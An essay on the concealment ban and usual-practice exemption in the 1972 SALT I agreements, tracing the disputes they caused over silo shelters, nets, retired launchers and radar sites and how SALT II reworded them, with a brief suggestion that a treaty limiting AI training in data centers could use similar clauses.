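# Usual-practice exemptions and grandfathering in bans on concealing AI activity

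## The SALT I ban on concealment and its exemption

An anti-concealment clause is a treaty duty not to hide restricted items or activities from the other side's verification. A usual-practice exemption is an accompanying sentence that says a party need not change specified ways of working to comply. Both appear in the SALT I agreements, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on May 26, 1972, at the end of the first round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defenses against long-range missiles, and the five-year Interim Agreement froze the construction of launchers for such missiles.

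Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each government checked the other's compliance using national technical means (NTM), its own remote tools such as satellites and signals collection. In 1964 the United States had proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, which the Soviet government refused, ostensibly because it required extensive inspections. Sidney Graybeal, who worked on the American side of the talks, gave this account in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the declassified record of a secret hearing. He added that the Soviet Union was behind in missiles in 1964 and probably did not want to bargain from weakness. From 1966, planners in Washington shifted from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, which were easier to monitor with NTM. A State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* also mentions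 intensive research into ways of verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory.

The two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) to handle disputes. It had one American and one Soviet commissioner, each with advisers, and met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. Either side could raise a complaint about compliance or a situation that looked ambiguous. The SCC had no judge, so the commissioners could do little more than ask questions, give explanations and reach agreements.

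Governments that agreed to limit AI would face a similar problem. The training runs that produce the most capable AI models occupy thousands of specialized chips in data centers for weeks or months. Satellite photographs can show the building and its power lines but not what the chips are computing. Many of these sites are multi-tenant clouds, where many customers share one provider's machines and buildings. Their operators already keep strangers out and customers' work confidential for ordinary commercial reasons. A ban on concealing AI activity would have to address these practices, and could do so with a sentence modeled on the 1972 exemption.

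A usual-practice exemption differs from grandfathering, which exempts facilities, equipment or models that already existed at a set date. The Interim Agreement also used grandfathering when it let each side finish the fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that it was actively building on the day of signature. That exemption covered only those launchers, so neither side could extend it by starting new ones. A usual-practice exemption protects a way of working, which can be repeated at new sites. For data centers, grandfathering would exempt a building that existed on a certain date, while a usual-practice exemption would let the operator keep barring outsiders from the machine hall, including in buildings it opens later.

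### The wording

NTI's *SALT I Interim Agreement* reprints the treaty with the two delegations' statements about it. In the first of Article V's three paragraphs, each party agrees to use its NTM in keeping with international law. In the second, each promises not to interfere with the other's NTM, which would rule out blinding a satellite, for example. The third bans "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" of the agreement by NTM, then adds the exemption: "This obligation shall not require changes" in a party's "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices." Article XII(3) of the ABM Treaty contains an identical sentence.

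To breach the ban, a state has to hide something on purpose. A roof over a missile silo blocks the view from above whatever the builders had in mind, and a photograph of the roof leaves their motive to inference. History is one of the better clues. A crew that worked under a roof for ten years before the treaty probably did not put it up because of the treaty. (The American defense of the shelters over Minuteman missile silos was that they kept the weather out and had no other purpose.)

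To be banned, a concealment measure must also impede verification of the agreement itself. Camouflage on a tank factory would be lawful, since neither SALT I agreement limited tanks. The negotiators did not settle how much hindrance was too much. In a State Department report of July 1979, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its hearing, officials distinguished between preventing verification and impeding it. They wrote that Soviet concealment had grown substantially in 1974 and that none of it had prevented verification, but that further growth of this kind could impede verification later. On that reading, the United States had reason to worry about the concealment but not yet to allege a breach.

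The exemption begins with "this obligation", in the singular, so it applies only to the ban on concealment. A state that had always jammed foreign sensors could not defend the jamming as its usual practice.

"Shall not require changes" is harder to interpret. It may simply clarify that ordinary factory routine is not deliberate concealment, and that nobody has to rebuild a factory to prove it. It may also be a true exception, under which even a practice intended to keep secrets may continue if it was current and falls under one of the four headings. The second reading is less comfortable but probably makes better sense of the drafting, because the word "deliberate" already excludes innocent routine and a clarification would add almost nothing. Under either reading, the sentence is weaker than a right to conceal, because it only spares a state from having to change what it already does. A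 state that introduces a new cover has made the change itself, so it has to defend the cover under the ban.

The exemption's scope depends on what "current" means, and the exemption gives no date. If it means current at the time of the complaint, then a practice that began last month qualifies, and the ban has almost no force. The date of signature is a much more sensible baseline, and a statement in the NTI reprint gives it some support. On May 6, 1972, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov offered to observe both agreements from the date of signature, without waiting for ratification, and the American delegation accepted in principle two weeks later. But the drafters included explicit dates elsewhere, which counts against reading one into the exemption. Article I bars new construction of fixed ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972, and Article III refers to submarines operational and under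 construction on the date of signature.

Article IV of the ABM Treaty also used "current" without a date, allowing test equipment at "current or additionally agreed" test ranges. Shortly before the talks ended, the American delegation handed over a list of ranges, which the Soviet side neither confirmed nor denied. In 1975 a new radar on the Kamchatka peninsula, which was not on the list, started an argument about whether a range had existed there in 1972. It would probably be harder to establish whether a way of assembling missiles was current in 1972, because it has no location or large equipment to identify it.

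No one wrote the practices down for both sides to consult, either in an annex to the agreement or in the statements that accompany it. For silos, the parties agreed not to increase the dimensions significantly, and then agreed that this meant by no more than 10–15 percent of the present dimensions. "Present" is no more exact than "current", but an analyst can measure a silo on a photograph and keep the figure. For practices, each government had only its own archive to go by. Graybeal advised analysts who were imagining how the Soviet Union might cheat to study both its "normal" practices and possible "altered" ones, which amounts to building a baseline in private. But proving a change from a private baseline may mean showing what one's satellites saw earlier. Graybeal called the protection of intelligence sources a critical consideration in deciding how to raise an issue in the SCC, though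 he knew of no case in which that concern had stopped the United States from making its argument.

The exemption covers construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul, which are all kinds of work on hardware. It does not list testing, storage, transport or everyday operation. The omission of testing mattered because one of the main worries about concealment in the 1970s was the encryption of telemetry, the data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. A state that encrypted its telemetry could argue that it was not impeding verification, but it would have had trouble claiming that the exemption applied.

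The remaining term, "practices", is ambiguous because a practice can be described more or less generally. Suppose a shipyard builds submarines under a roof. An official who describes the practice as building submarines indoors will see a new hall at a second yard as more of the same. Another, who describes it as building one class of boat in one particular hall, will see a change. The exemption's wording doesn't settle which description is right. It also doesn't settle whether crews at an existing site may use the same kind of cover on three times as many objects as before. When the United States raised Soviet concealment with the Soviet side after the increase of 1974, it was concerned that the pattern was expanding, so American officials treated scale as relevant. That is a reasonable position, but a Soviet lawyer could have answered that a practice is still current when people do it more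 often.

### Who wanted the exemption

A common explanation is that the sentence protected the covered halls where Soviet shipyards built missile submarines. The evidence is circumstantial, though some of it is suggestive.

The best clue is a statement the United States delegation made on May 20, 1972, six days before the signing. In the NTI reprint, under the heading "Covered Facilities", the delegation stressed the importance of Article V, particularly its application to "fitting out or berthing submarines". Fitting out (installing equipment once the hull is in the water) and berthing (mooring) both happen after a submarine has left the building hall. The delegation did not mention construction, the first activity in the exemption. The statement would make sense if the delegation had accepted roofs over the halls but wanted to prevent them at the quayside.

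A second clue comes from the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*, in the State Department's Foreign Relations series. The Verification Panel was the White House group that worked out American positions for SALT. In early June 1972 it was trying to establish when a Soviet submarine counted as "under construction", which affected when the Soviet Union would have to start dismantling older launchers to make room for new ones. Lieutenant General Royal Allison, who had discussed the matter with a Soviet admiral, said the Soviets counted a submarine as under construction once its hull arrived in the construction hall. Bruce Clarke of the CIA reported that hull sections were lined up outside the hall, ready to go in. Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, recalled a Soviet complaint that the Americans were trying to interfere with Soviet naval construction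 practices by pressing for definitions. Raymond Garthoff, another negotiator, confirmed this.

The phrase "construction practices" is close to the wording of the exemption, and Soviet officials evidently cared about the hall as a boundary. But the dispute was about counting, and nobody at the meeting mentioned the exemption or concealment.

There are also reasons to doubt that the exemption was written only for submarines. The ABM Treaty contains the same sentence, and that treaty permitted no missile defenses at sea. The drafters may have copied the wording so that the two agreements would match. Or they may have wanted a broader exemption, since "conversion" fits work on land-based launchers at least as well, and Article II of the Interim Agreement uses "convert" for that work. The United States may also have had its own reason to want the exemption, because its crews had been covering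 missile silos during construction and modernization since 1962, so the exemption need not have come from one government alone.

The Foreign Relations volume on SALT is not an obvious place to find a record of the bargaining over the exemption. The Office of the Historian's *Index* to the volume has no entry for concealment or covered facilities, although its many references to verification could easily include a passage on either. The Office of the Historian explains that the volume documents policy in Washington, and its editor relied heavily on Nixon's presidential files. Bargaining in Helsinki or Vienna over a minor sentence would more likely have left traces in the delegations' records, or in the memoirs that Smith and Garthoff later wrote. The treaty papers and the Verification Panel minutes do not identify who proposed the exemption, so the submarine-hall explanation is plausible but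 unproven.

### Graybeal's case for leaving concealment undefined

Graybeal thought the negotiators were right not to define their terms, at least for the ban, even though that left much open. His opinion carries some weight because he had worked on foreign missile and space programs at the CIA for fourteen years and was the American commissioner on the SCC from 1973 to 1976, when the first complaints came in. In September 1979 the Senate was considering the SALT II treaty, and critics wanted more specific language than SALT I had contained.

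Graybeal accepted part of their argument. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that an agreement will not last unless the parties agree on clear definitions of what they are limiting and how far. But he thought that precision could backfire in rules about conduct. His first example was the ABM Treaty's ban on testing other equipment, such as air-defense radars, "in an ABM mode". If the treaty set a numerical threshold for such a test, the other side could design its tests to avoid crossing it. General language let the United States challenge anything that looked wrong.

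Graybeal then applied this to "deliberate concealment measures", with telemetry especially in mind, and he had a second reason for leaving that term undefined. To define the offense exactly, American negotiators would have had to specify which telemetry channels they needed for monitoring. Soviet engineers would then have learned what the United States could intercept and what it found useful. Graybeal also considered Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring one of the best deterrents to cheating, and a definition would have reduced it. He concluded that the United States could better challenge future Soviet conduct without one.

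The argument from secrecy seems to me​ the wrong place to attack him.

A list of channels would indeed have been valuable to Soviet intelligence. The argument from flexibility is weaker, because being free to raise a challenge did not mean the challenge would succeed. The SCC had no one to rule on a challenge, and the more open the term, the easier it was to deny that it applied. Graybeal also told the senators that the "spirit of the agreement" was an American invention with little meaning to the Soviets, who went by the letter. If he was right, vague wording gave American officials little to hold the Soviets to.

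The record of the 1970s partly supports him. After the United States raised the issue of growing Soviet concealment, its analysts concluded in early 1975 that the pattern no longer appeared to be expanding. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, wrote that in every case the United States had raised, either the Soviet practice had stopped or later information had allayed the concern. Buchheim was a serving official whose administration wanted SALT II ratified, so his account should be treated with some caution. Concealment may also have remained above its 1972 level after it stopped growing, and the State Department did not report that Soviet crews had returned to that level.

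Critics judged Soviet concealment much more harshly than the State Department did. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* refers to a "massive Soviet camouflage and concealment effort since 1972". The judgments differ partly because the term was undefined. With no agreed measure of concealment, two analysts could look at similar activity and disagree about whether it mattered. Vagueness therefore helps the side that conceals, which can continue while its opponents argue among themselves. The vagueness also caused political trouble in the United States. In a 1975 conversation in the Ford Library, Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, complained that Senator Henry Jackson was using loopholes and ambiguities in the first agreement to build a case against the next one. Concealment at missile test and production facilities was among the four issues on Kissinger's list.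 The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* warned that legalistic defenses could be self-defeating if American officials took too little account of the political context.

The open wording gave both parties flexibility. Soviet officials used it to complain about the Minuteman shelters, which Graybeal considered the only real and legitimate concern they raised. According to Buchheim, the Soviets insisted on raising roughly as many complaints against the United States as it brought against them.

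Graybeal was defending the vagueness of the ban, however, which gives the challenger more to complain about, and he did not discuss how a vague exemption gives the accused more to say in reply. He had seen an exemption used this way in another dispute. In April 1972 the United States explained what it would regard as testing a radar in an ABM mode, and said that radars used for range safety or instrumentation would not count. When American officials later objected that a Soviet air-defense radar, part of the SA-5 system, seemed to have tracked ballistic missiles in flight, the Soviet side answered that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for range safety or instrumentation. The tracking stopped soon afterward, but Graybeal conceded that the American statement "may have hurt us".

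## Disputes over silo covers, old launchers and existing sites

Neither government brought a compliance complaint to the SCC until early 1975, when the United States asked for a special session. In his 1979 testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Graybeal listed eight American complaints and five Soviet ones. Several depended on what already existed in 1972. A Soviet complaint about American silos came closest to testing the usual-practice exemption.

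### The Minuteman shelters

Crews building or refitting silos for Minuteman, the main American ICBM, worked under environmental shelters, which are temporary covers that keep off the weather. According to the State Department's compliance report of July 1979, the shelters measured either 300 or 700 square feet from 1962 through 1972. From 1973, crews modernizing the silos and hardening them against attack used prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve of these were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks depending on the weather.

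A square shelter of 700 square feet would be about 26 feet on a side, and one of 2,700 square feet about 52. The new covers had nearly four times the area of the largest earlier ones and nine times that of the smallest. Twelve shelters were few for a country with 1,054 ICBM launchers, but in constant use, at four weeks a silo, they would cover about 150 silos in a year.

A Soviet analyst had reason to care what happened under the silo covers. The parties had agreed not to enlarge their silos by more than 10–15 percent, and a satellite photograph shows the mouth of a silo but not its depth. Digging is easiest to notice while it is under way, from the machinery and excavated earth, and a large roof would hide much of that. The limit was also looser than it sounded. According to minutes of the National Security Council (1975), Kissinger told President Ford in March 1975 that the negotiators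 had never settled whether it applied in all directions or just one. The Heritage Foundation calculated that a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper would have almost 52 percent more volume.

The Soviet side argued that the shelters were inconsistent with Article V of the Interim Agreement because they could count as deliberate concealment, and that their use should stop. American officials replied that crews used the shelters only for protection from the weather. If that was true, the ban on deliberate concealment did not cover the shelters, and the United States did not need the exemption.

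The State Department report quotes the exemption at the start of its account of this dispute but makes no further use of it, and it describes no argument by either government about current practices. There may still have been one, because the SCC met in private and the fuller record of its discussions, sent to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee the same month, was top secret. But American officials had a good reason not to invoke the exemption, since they would have had to say what American practice had been in 1972, including the figure of 700 square feet.

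If the United States had relied on the exemption anyway, it could have shown that covering silos during construction and modernization was a ten-year-old practice in 1972, but not that the practice had included 2,700 square feet of prefabricated shelter. An American lawyer would have described the practice by its purpose, keeping the weather off a silo while people work on it, and added that bigger jobs need bigger roofs. A Soviet lawyer would have described it by what a satellite can photograph, which would have limited it to covers of 700 square feet or less. Both descriptions are accurate, so the outcome would have depended on which one was used.

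The Soviet description fits the agreement better. Article V protected each side's ability to observe the other, so a change in how much a cover hides should matter. Going back to smaller shelters would also only have undone the United States' own change of 1973 and kept the practice of 1972. But this reading leaves no room for techniques to change, although the agreement let both sides modernize their silos. A crew hardening a silo in January may have been unable to do the job under a roof that suited the work of 1962.

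The dispute ended with the question unanswered. In early 1977 the two governments confirmed that neither should use silo shelters that impede verification. The United States then cut the size of its shelters by almost half, to roughly 1,400 square feet, which was still about twice the largest size of the earlier period. Soviet officials said the smaller shelters still hindered their monitoring. American officials answered that they had made the change to meet Soviet concerns, had been in compliance all along, and saw no need to do more.

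In November 1978 the Soviet side returned with a better argument against the shelters. The SALT II treaty, then under negotiation, would count missiles with several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) separately. Minuteman III carried MIRVs and Minuteman II did not, so Soviet analysts had to be able to tell which silos held which, and the Soviet side said the shelters made this harder. Kissinger had told Ford in 1975 that one advantage of the Soviet negotiating position was that Moscow would not press the distinction between the two missiles. The United States offered to give up the shelters and stopped using them in May 1979. The negotiators then recorded a common understanding, attached to SALT II, that neither side would use shelters that impede verification over ICBM silos.

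Under the new rule, only a shelter's effect mattered, not the crew's reasons for putting it up. This was a real concession by the United States, because its defense had rested entirely on those reasons, but by then American crews had been using large shelters for about six years.

### Soviet covers and nets

The growth in Soviet concealment that alarmed Washington came in 1974, the year after the American shelters grew, but no American account connects the two. In early 1975 the Americans complained essentially about the scale of the concealment, and the Soviets could have made the same complaint about Minuteman.

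American analysts concluded within a few months that the expansion had stopped. The timing suggests that the complaint may have worked, but the Soviet crews may also have finished whatever they were covering, and a few months is a short time in which to judge a trend. The Heritage Foundation asked whether some concealment was continuing, and it probably was. Graybeal ranked the issue fifth of the eight American complaints by importance to American security.

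The State Department did not publish what the Soviet crews had covered. In June 1978, the Heritage Foundation reported a charge that canvas and planking covered large parts of the yard at Severomorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, where crews assembled and refitted Delta-class submarines. It also mentioned similar coverings at Khabarovsk in Siberia. According to Heritage, the Soviet Union answered that covering certain work areas in its submarine yards was a standard construction and conversion practice, much older than SALT I, and therefore legal.

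If that report is accurate, it describes the only known case of a government using the substance of the exemption to defend itself. But Heritage gave no source, and the State Department's account of the 1974 dispute does not mention such a defense. Heritage may have had good information from officials, or it may have been repeating what people in Washington expected the Soviet Union to argue.

Heritage fairly concluded that the exemption "virtually invites circumvention", but it went much too far in concluding that the agreement's central provisions on verification had become practically worthless. The Interim Agreement limited the number of launchers, and the parties did not count a new submarine's launchers until the boat had left the yard and begun its sea trials. American monitoring of submarines did have gaps. In 1975 the CIA expected the Soviet side to report six launchers above the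 level at which it had to start retiring old ones, and the Soviets reported 23. Analysts were able to confirm the Soviet figure afterward. A covered yard could hide a submarine's design or delay the boat's discovery, but it could not do much to hide the total number of launchers.

In *The Faces of Verification*, RAND analyst Robert Perry (1977) gave an early description of the exemption as a loophole. He mentioned an American perception that the Soviets had "taken unfair advantage" of what he called the grandfather clause on concealment. He also listed concealment that a state could justify under the clause as one way to defeat NTM without attacking them. His evidence for that perception was the public argument of 1975, which is good evidence of what Americans believed but weak evidence of what Soviet crews did. The term "grandfather clause" also makes the exemption sound narrower than it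 was, since Soviet officials could not have used a true grandfather clause to defend new covers.

A remark by Carl Duckett of the CIA at the National Security Council meeting of March 5, 1975, is the clearest sign that American officials took the exemption seriously. Duckett and William Colby, the director of central intelligence, were showing President Ford photographs of a Soviet missile test center with equipment under nets. Duckett pointed out that such nets had been in place before SALT I, so the Soviets could argue that they were not changing their practices, and nobody at the meeting disputed this.

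Ford asked whether the cover was a violation. Colby said no and called it an ambiguity, because the Soviet Union had never agreed not to develop mobile missiles. Kissinger added that it had not agreed to controls on its test range either, but he thought deploying missiles under netting would plainly be a violation. Graybeal replied that there was no evidence of such deployment and that all the nets were at test ranges. Another net had covered a revetment, a protective embankment. When the crew removed the net, only the revetment was there, since whatever had been underneath could be moved.

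The same briefing covered a dummy submarine made of rubber, which American satellites had seen bent. Colby thought it was probably a decoy for bombers. Kissinger said he did not know what it violated. The episode shows how hard it was to connect Soviet secrecy with particular treaty obligations. Colby attributed the dummies to a general fondness for secrecy, and it is hard to prove that a state hid something because of a treaty when it hides things out of habit.

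In early 1977 American analysts spotted a large net over a test silo that Soviet crews were converting. This was a stronger case than the earlier ones because a net keeps out neither rain nor cold, so the Soviets could not defend it as protection from the weather, and because the silo was a fixed object whose size the parties had agreed to limit. The United States argued that the net could hide an enlargement of the silo and that covering a silo reduces the confidence on which arms control depends. The Soviet side replied that the Interim Agreement did not apply to the activity, and later removed the net.

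"Conversion" is one of the four kinds of work listed in the exemption, and Duckett had already sketched the defense. Yet the Soviet reply, as the State Department recounts it, did not mention current practices. One likely reason is that a government invoking the exemption admits that the agreement applies and invites the other side to ask for evidence of what crews were doing in 1972. Denying that the agreement covers the activity requires no such evidence. American officials may have reasoned the same way about Minuteman, where a defense based on motive also required no records.

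In early 1977 the United States was objecting to a Soviet net while still defending its own, smaller shelters. It objected to the net because of the effect of covering a silo, but defended the shelters on the basis of their purpose. American officials could fairly say that a shelter has an obvious innocent use and a net does not. But Heritage's proposed rule, that whoever conceals something must prove that it is permitted, would have been awkward for the United States too, because American crews could have proved that it snowed in Montana but could not have proved that nobody had deepened the silo under the shelter.

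### Retired launchers

The Soviet Union also complained about launchers that the United States had stopped using long before the talks. By the end of 1966, the United States had deactivated all 177 launchers for Atlas and Titan I, two early American ICBMs, but had not demolished them. The SCC's detailed procedures for dismantling launchers took effect in July 1974. One principle was that reactivating a dismantled launcher should take substantially longer than building a new one. In early 1975 the Soviet side asked, in effect, whether the 177 launchers met that standard.

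The Americans answered that they didn't have to, because neither the Interim Agreement nor the procedures applied to launchers that were obsolete and out of service before the agreement existed. This was a grandfathering argument, and the dates supported it. American officials also supplied information on the condition of the sites to show that nobody could reactivate them easily or quickly. Senator Frank Church, who chaired the hearing before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that a silo in his own state of Idaho had been filled with pesticides and other poisons. Graybeal suggested that others might now be houses or bars.

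Graybeal thought the complaint was insincere. He believed Soviet officials knew as much about the launchers as the Americans did and wanted to keep the number of complaints from each side even. Buchheim was more sympathetic. He noted that some of the 177 launchers were substantially intact and that the United States had not destroyed them as thoroughly as the later procedures required. He said Americans found nothing wrong with this "because we are the good guys."

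Buchheim had a point. The launchers numbered about a sixth of the American ICBM force, and the United States had proposed strict dismantling rules when only the Soviet Union had launchers to dismantle. (Graybeal said the American negotiators got about 80 percent of what they had asked for.) A Soviet official could reasonably resent having to take apart old launchers to an exacting standard while older American ones stood intact with their doors shut. The justification is that the Soviet launchers were in service when the agreement began and the American ones were not, but a satellite photograph of an intact silo does not show when it went out of service.

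Verification was easier for the Soviet Union than it would have been for the United States if the roles had been reversed. Graybeal told Church that Soviet officials could consult county records, read American publications, or drive to a site and look. Buchheim agreed, but said the Soviets, who insisted on national technical means (NTM), would never admit that a treaty provided for verification by reading *Time* magazine.

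The State Department reported that discussion of the launchers stopped in mid-1975. Graybeal remembered that the Soviet side would not let the issue drop while other disputes were open. SALT II settled it by excluding the 177 launchers by name and number, so that the United States did not have to do what Graybeal called "buy them back from the farmer." The launchers were easy to list because they were fixed, the United States knew the status of each, and no one was building more. A similar list could not have settled the argument over silo shelters.

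### The Kamchatka test range

The dispute over Kamchatka arose because the two sides had not agreed on a list of existing test ranges. In 1972 the American delegation handed over a list that omitted Kamchatka, and the Soviet side replied only that national technical means (NTM) were enough to prevent misunderstanding. In October 1975 Soviet crews installed an ABM radar at Kamchatka, where missiles from Soviet tests came down. If Kamchatka was not a "current" range in 1972, installing the radar created a new range without the American agreement that the ABM Treaty required.

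However, Kamchatka already had an older ABM radar. The State Department accepted that the radar could be taken to establish Kamchatka as a test range when the treaty was signed. The Soviet side then said that a range with radar instrumentation had existed there on the date of signature, and that it would be "prepared to consider" Kamchatka a current range. This wording is odd, because whether a range existed in 1972 is a matter of fact and does not depend on what a government was willing to consider in 1975.

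The Heritage Foundation criticized the American list for making Soviet evasion easier. The criticism is partly right, since a complete list might have drawn a clearer answer, and the Americans should have thought of the older radar. But the larger mistake was to treat Soviet silence as settling the matter. Graybeal, discussing one-sided American statements in general, warned the senators that a party that says nothing has not agreed and keeps the most freedom for later. The Soviet delegation gave up nothing by keeping quiet in 1972, so three years later it could still choose how to interpret its silence.

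The United States used the dispute to get the list it had wanted. It continued the exchange until the Soviet side acknowledged that Kamchatka was an ABM test range and that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, were the only two in the Soviet Union. The two sides also clarified how they would establish any further range. The Soviet Union kept its radar, which the State Department considered strategically insignificant, and the word "current" gained a definite meaning for Soviet test ranges. This was a good bargain for the United States, and it was possible mainly because a test range has large equipment on it and this radar did not matter much.

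### Thule and Fylingdales

In the 1980s the governments argued about existing sites again, and this time they could not settle the matter quietly. The ABM Treaty barred each side from deploying early-warning radars in future except on the edge of its territory and facing outward. A radar on the border is mainly useful for warning, but a large one in the interior might help to guide defensive missiles. The United States already had early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, neither of them on the edge of its territory, but these were lawful because the rule applied only to future deployments.

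The United States then began replacing the equipment at both sites with phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once. Soviet officials objected that these were new radars in places where the treaty allowed no new ones. American officials answered that the sites predated the treaty and that modernizing them was allowed.

This problem is similar to that of the silo shelters. If the treaty exempted the radar equipment that stood at Thule in 1972, the exemption ended when the United States replaced it. If the treaty exempted the site and its function, the United States could go on improving the radar there indefinitely. The phrase "in the future" is compatible with both readings, because a replacement can be both a new deployment and the continuation of an old station.

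The United States had already described new radars as replacements in 1978, when the Soviet side asked about two phased-array radars in Massachusetts and California and American officials replied that they were taking over from obsolete early-warning radars. Those two sites satisfied the treaty's location rule whether or not the radars were replacements, but the American case for Thule and Fylingdales depended entirely on the radars there being replacements. An agreed statement attached to the treaty also restricted powerful phased-array radars, with exceptions for those the treaty allowed elsewhere and for radars that tracked objects in space or served as NTM. The restrictions therefore covered the type of equipment as well as its location, which helps the Soviet argument.

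The Soviet objection was therefore respectable on the treaty's wording but weaker on its purpose. The drafters wanted to prevent a nationwide missile defense, and a radar in Greenland or Yorkshire, facing the routes that Soviet missiles would take, contributed little to one. An exemption that expired with the original electronics would also have forced the United States to choose between failing radars and none, although both sides benefited from reliable warning. A compromise might have allowed replacement up to a power limit, much as the Interim Agreement let the parties modernize silos within a size limit.

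The argument became entangled with a more serious one over a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987) placed the radar some 465 miles from the nearest border, facing inward across more than 2,200 miles of Soviet territory. In 1985 Soviet officials offered to stop work there if the United States gave up its plans for Thule and Fylingdales, but the United States refused. Krasnoyarsk was a new site, so the Soviet Union could not claim that it was continuing anything. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

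Graybeal had told the senators in 1979 that it was a mistake to make the settlement of one compliance dispute depend on another. The 1985 offer illustrates why, because it treated a plain breach and an arguable one alike and so gave the United States a reason not to discuss the arguable one on its merits. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, found that the SCC, the forum for such discussions, had been particularly active under President Carter but had its role "heavily downplayed" during Reagan's first term. Public allegations of Soviet cheating further limited what the commissioners could usefully say to each other.

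### How much was exploitation

By the 1980s many American critics saw these disputes as parts of a single pattern. In *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a 1980 article in *International Security Review*, Senator Gordon Humphrey argued that the Soviet Union had repeatedly circumvented or broken SALT I and that successive administrations had misled the public about it. He also cited congressional complaints that officials had withheld intelligence on possible violations, sometimes for months. The General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a panel of outside advisers to the president, made the broadest case in a 1984 report covering a quarter century of Soviet conduct.

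Graybeal, by contrast, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he knew of no Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty or the Interim Agreement. He did know of one clear violation of the procedures that the SCC had written. In early 1976 Soviet crews missed the four-month deadline for dismantling 41 old ICBM launchers. The Soviet side admitted this before the United States raised it. It promised to finish by June 1 and to keep further missile submarines from starting sea trials until then, and the State Department reported that it kept both promises. The columnist Jack Anderson, however, wrote that the launchers were not scrapped until October and that Soviet officials had blamed the winter.

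Graybeal had run the American side of the SCC, so he too had an interest in this record looking good. There is also evidence that officials held back intelligence, so the public account may be incomplete. But that evidence does not show what the missing reports contained, and Humphrey was rather too quick to treat the suppression as proof of violations.

Later evidence removed some of the suspicions. In 1973 American analysts found Soviet crews building silos of an unfamiliar design, about 150 according to Heritage. They would have been a gross violation if they were for missiles, but the Soviet side said they were launch-control centers. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the National Security Council that if this was a disguise, it was a very expensive one, with tunnels, underground buildings and elaborate electronics. The United States accepted the explanation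 in 1977. Heritage still thought the silos deserved watching because the Soviets might convert them later, but that possibility is a poor basis for an accusation.

The SS-19 missile is the best proof that the Soviet Union exploited SALT I. The agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation refused to define "heavy". Soviet crews then replaced the SS-11, with a volume of 69 cubic meters, with the SS-19, at roughly 100, in silos that stayed within the size limit. Kissinger told Ford that he thought this was legal and that the United States could do the same with its planned MX missile. He was right about the text, but the Soviet Union had deliberately used a gap it had insisted on keeping, and critics were right to take this as a warning about how Soviet officials would read other vague terms.

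That makes it plausible that they used the exemption in the same way, but the direct evidence is thin. It consists of Heritage's unsourced report about the submarine yards, the perception that Perry described, and Duckett's prediction of what the Soviets might argue. The CIA wrote in a 1986 memorandum, which Dewey quoted, that since SALT I "Soviet concealment activities have become more extensive and disturbing". This is good evidence that concealment grew, but not that the exemption protected the growth. In one respect it weakens the case that it did, because concealment that has become much more extensive since 1972 is harder to defend as the practice of that year.

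Heritage objected that the exemption made old Soviet covers legal, while Humphrey objected to new concealment that he said broke the rules. His most recent example was a canvas tarpaulin that, according to press reports in May 1980, Soviet crews had stretched over part of a huge, newly launched submarine. He said it arguably violated SALT II, which both governments had signed but the Senate had not approved. A newly launched submarine is still being fitted out, the stage that the American delegation had singled out in its May 1972 statement. Whether the tarpaulin was a new practice depended on what Soviet crews had done at that stage in 1972, which the two governments had never written down.

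## How later treaties rewrote the exemption

SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna on June 18, 1979, repeats the 1972 exemption word for word in Article XV(3), despite seven years of complaints about nets and shelters. The negotiators tightened the rules around the exemption instead. Drafters kept protecting current practices until 1987, when they began naming the covers they would accept.

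### The drafts of 1975

American negotiators had sought a broader obligation. The working draft of November 13, 1975, in the Ford Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, puts each side's disputed proposals in brackets. In its article on verification, the ban on deliberate concealment and the exemption both appear outside the brackets. An American proposal after them would have each party use its "best efforts" to avoid measures and practices that unintentionally impede verification.

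The exemption applies only to the ban on deliberate concealment, so it probably would not have covered this new duty. A Soviet yard that had always built submarines under a roof could have kept the roof without breaching the ban, but the Soviet government would still have had to explain why the yard could not manage with less cover. "Best efforts" is a soft standard, so the Arctic winter might have been a sufficient explanation, but long-standing practice would no longer have been enough on its own.

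The proposal would also have caused problems for the United States, which had defended the Minuteman shelters by saying they were only for the weather. That defense would not satisfy a duty to avoid impeding verification even accidentally. The United States may have thought the trade worthwhile, since it depended on satellites more than the Soviet Union did. It is also possible that the people drafting SALT II had not consulted the people answering Soviet complaints in the SCC.

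The two delegations also disagreed about the meaning of "deliberate concealment". An American definition of October 10 expressly included measures "associated with testing". Four days later the Soviet side proposed two versions, both limiting the term to "special measures" for hiding or concealing. The word "special" would have given the Soviet Union a second exemption, much wider than the one it had. A net that crews routinely put up at a test range is arguably not a special measure, even if the routine is new. And if a measure had to be "for hiding", a roof that also kept off snow might have fallen outside the ban.

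Neither side got its definition. *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979), the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the final text, defines deliberate concealment measures as those "carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede" verification. This is close to one of the Soviet versions of October 14, without the words about special measures for hiding. An innocent purpose remained a defense under this definition, even though the wording sounds circular. A crew that covers a silo to keep it dry acts deliberately, but not in order to impede verification.

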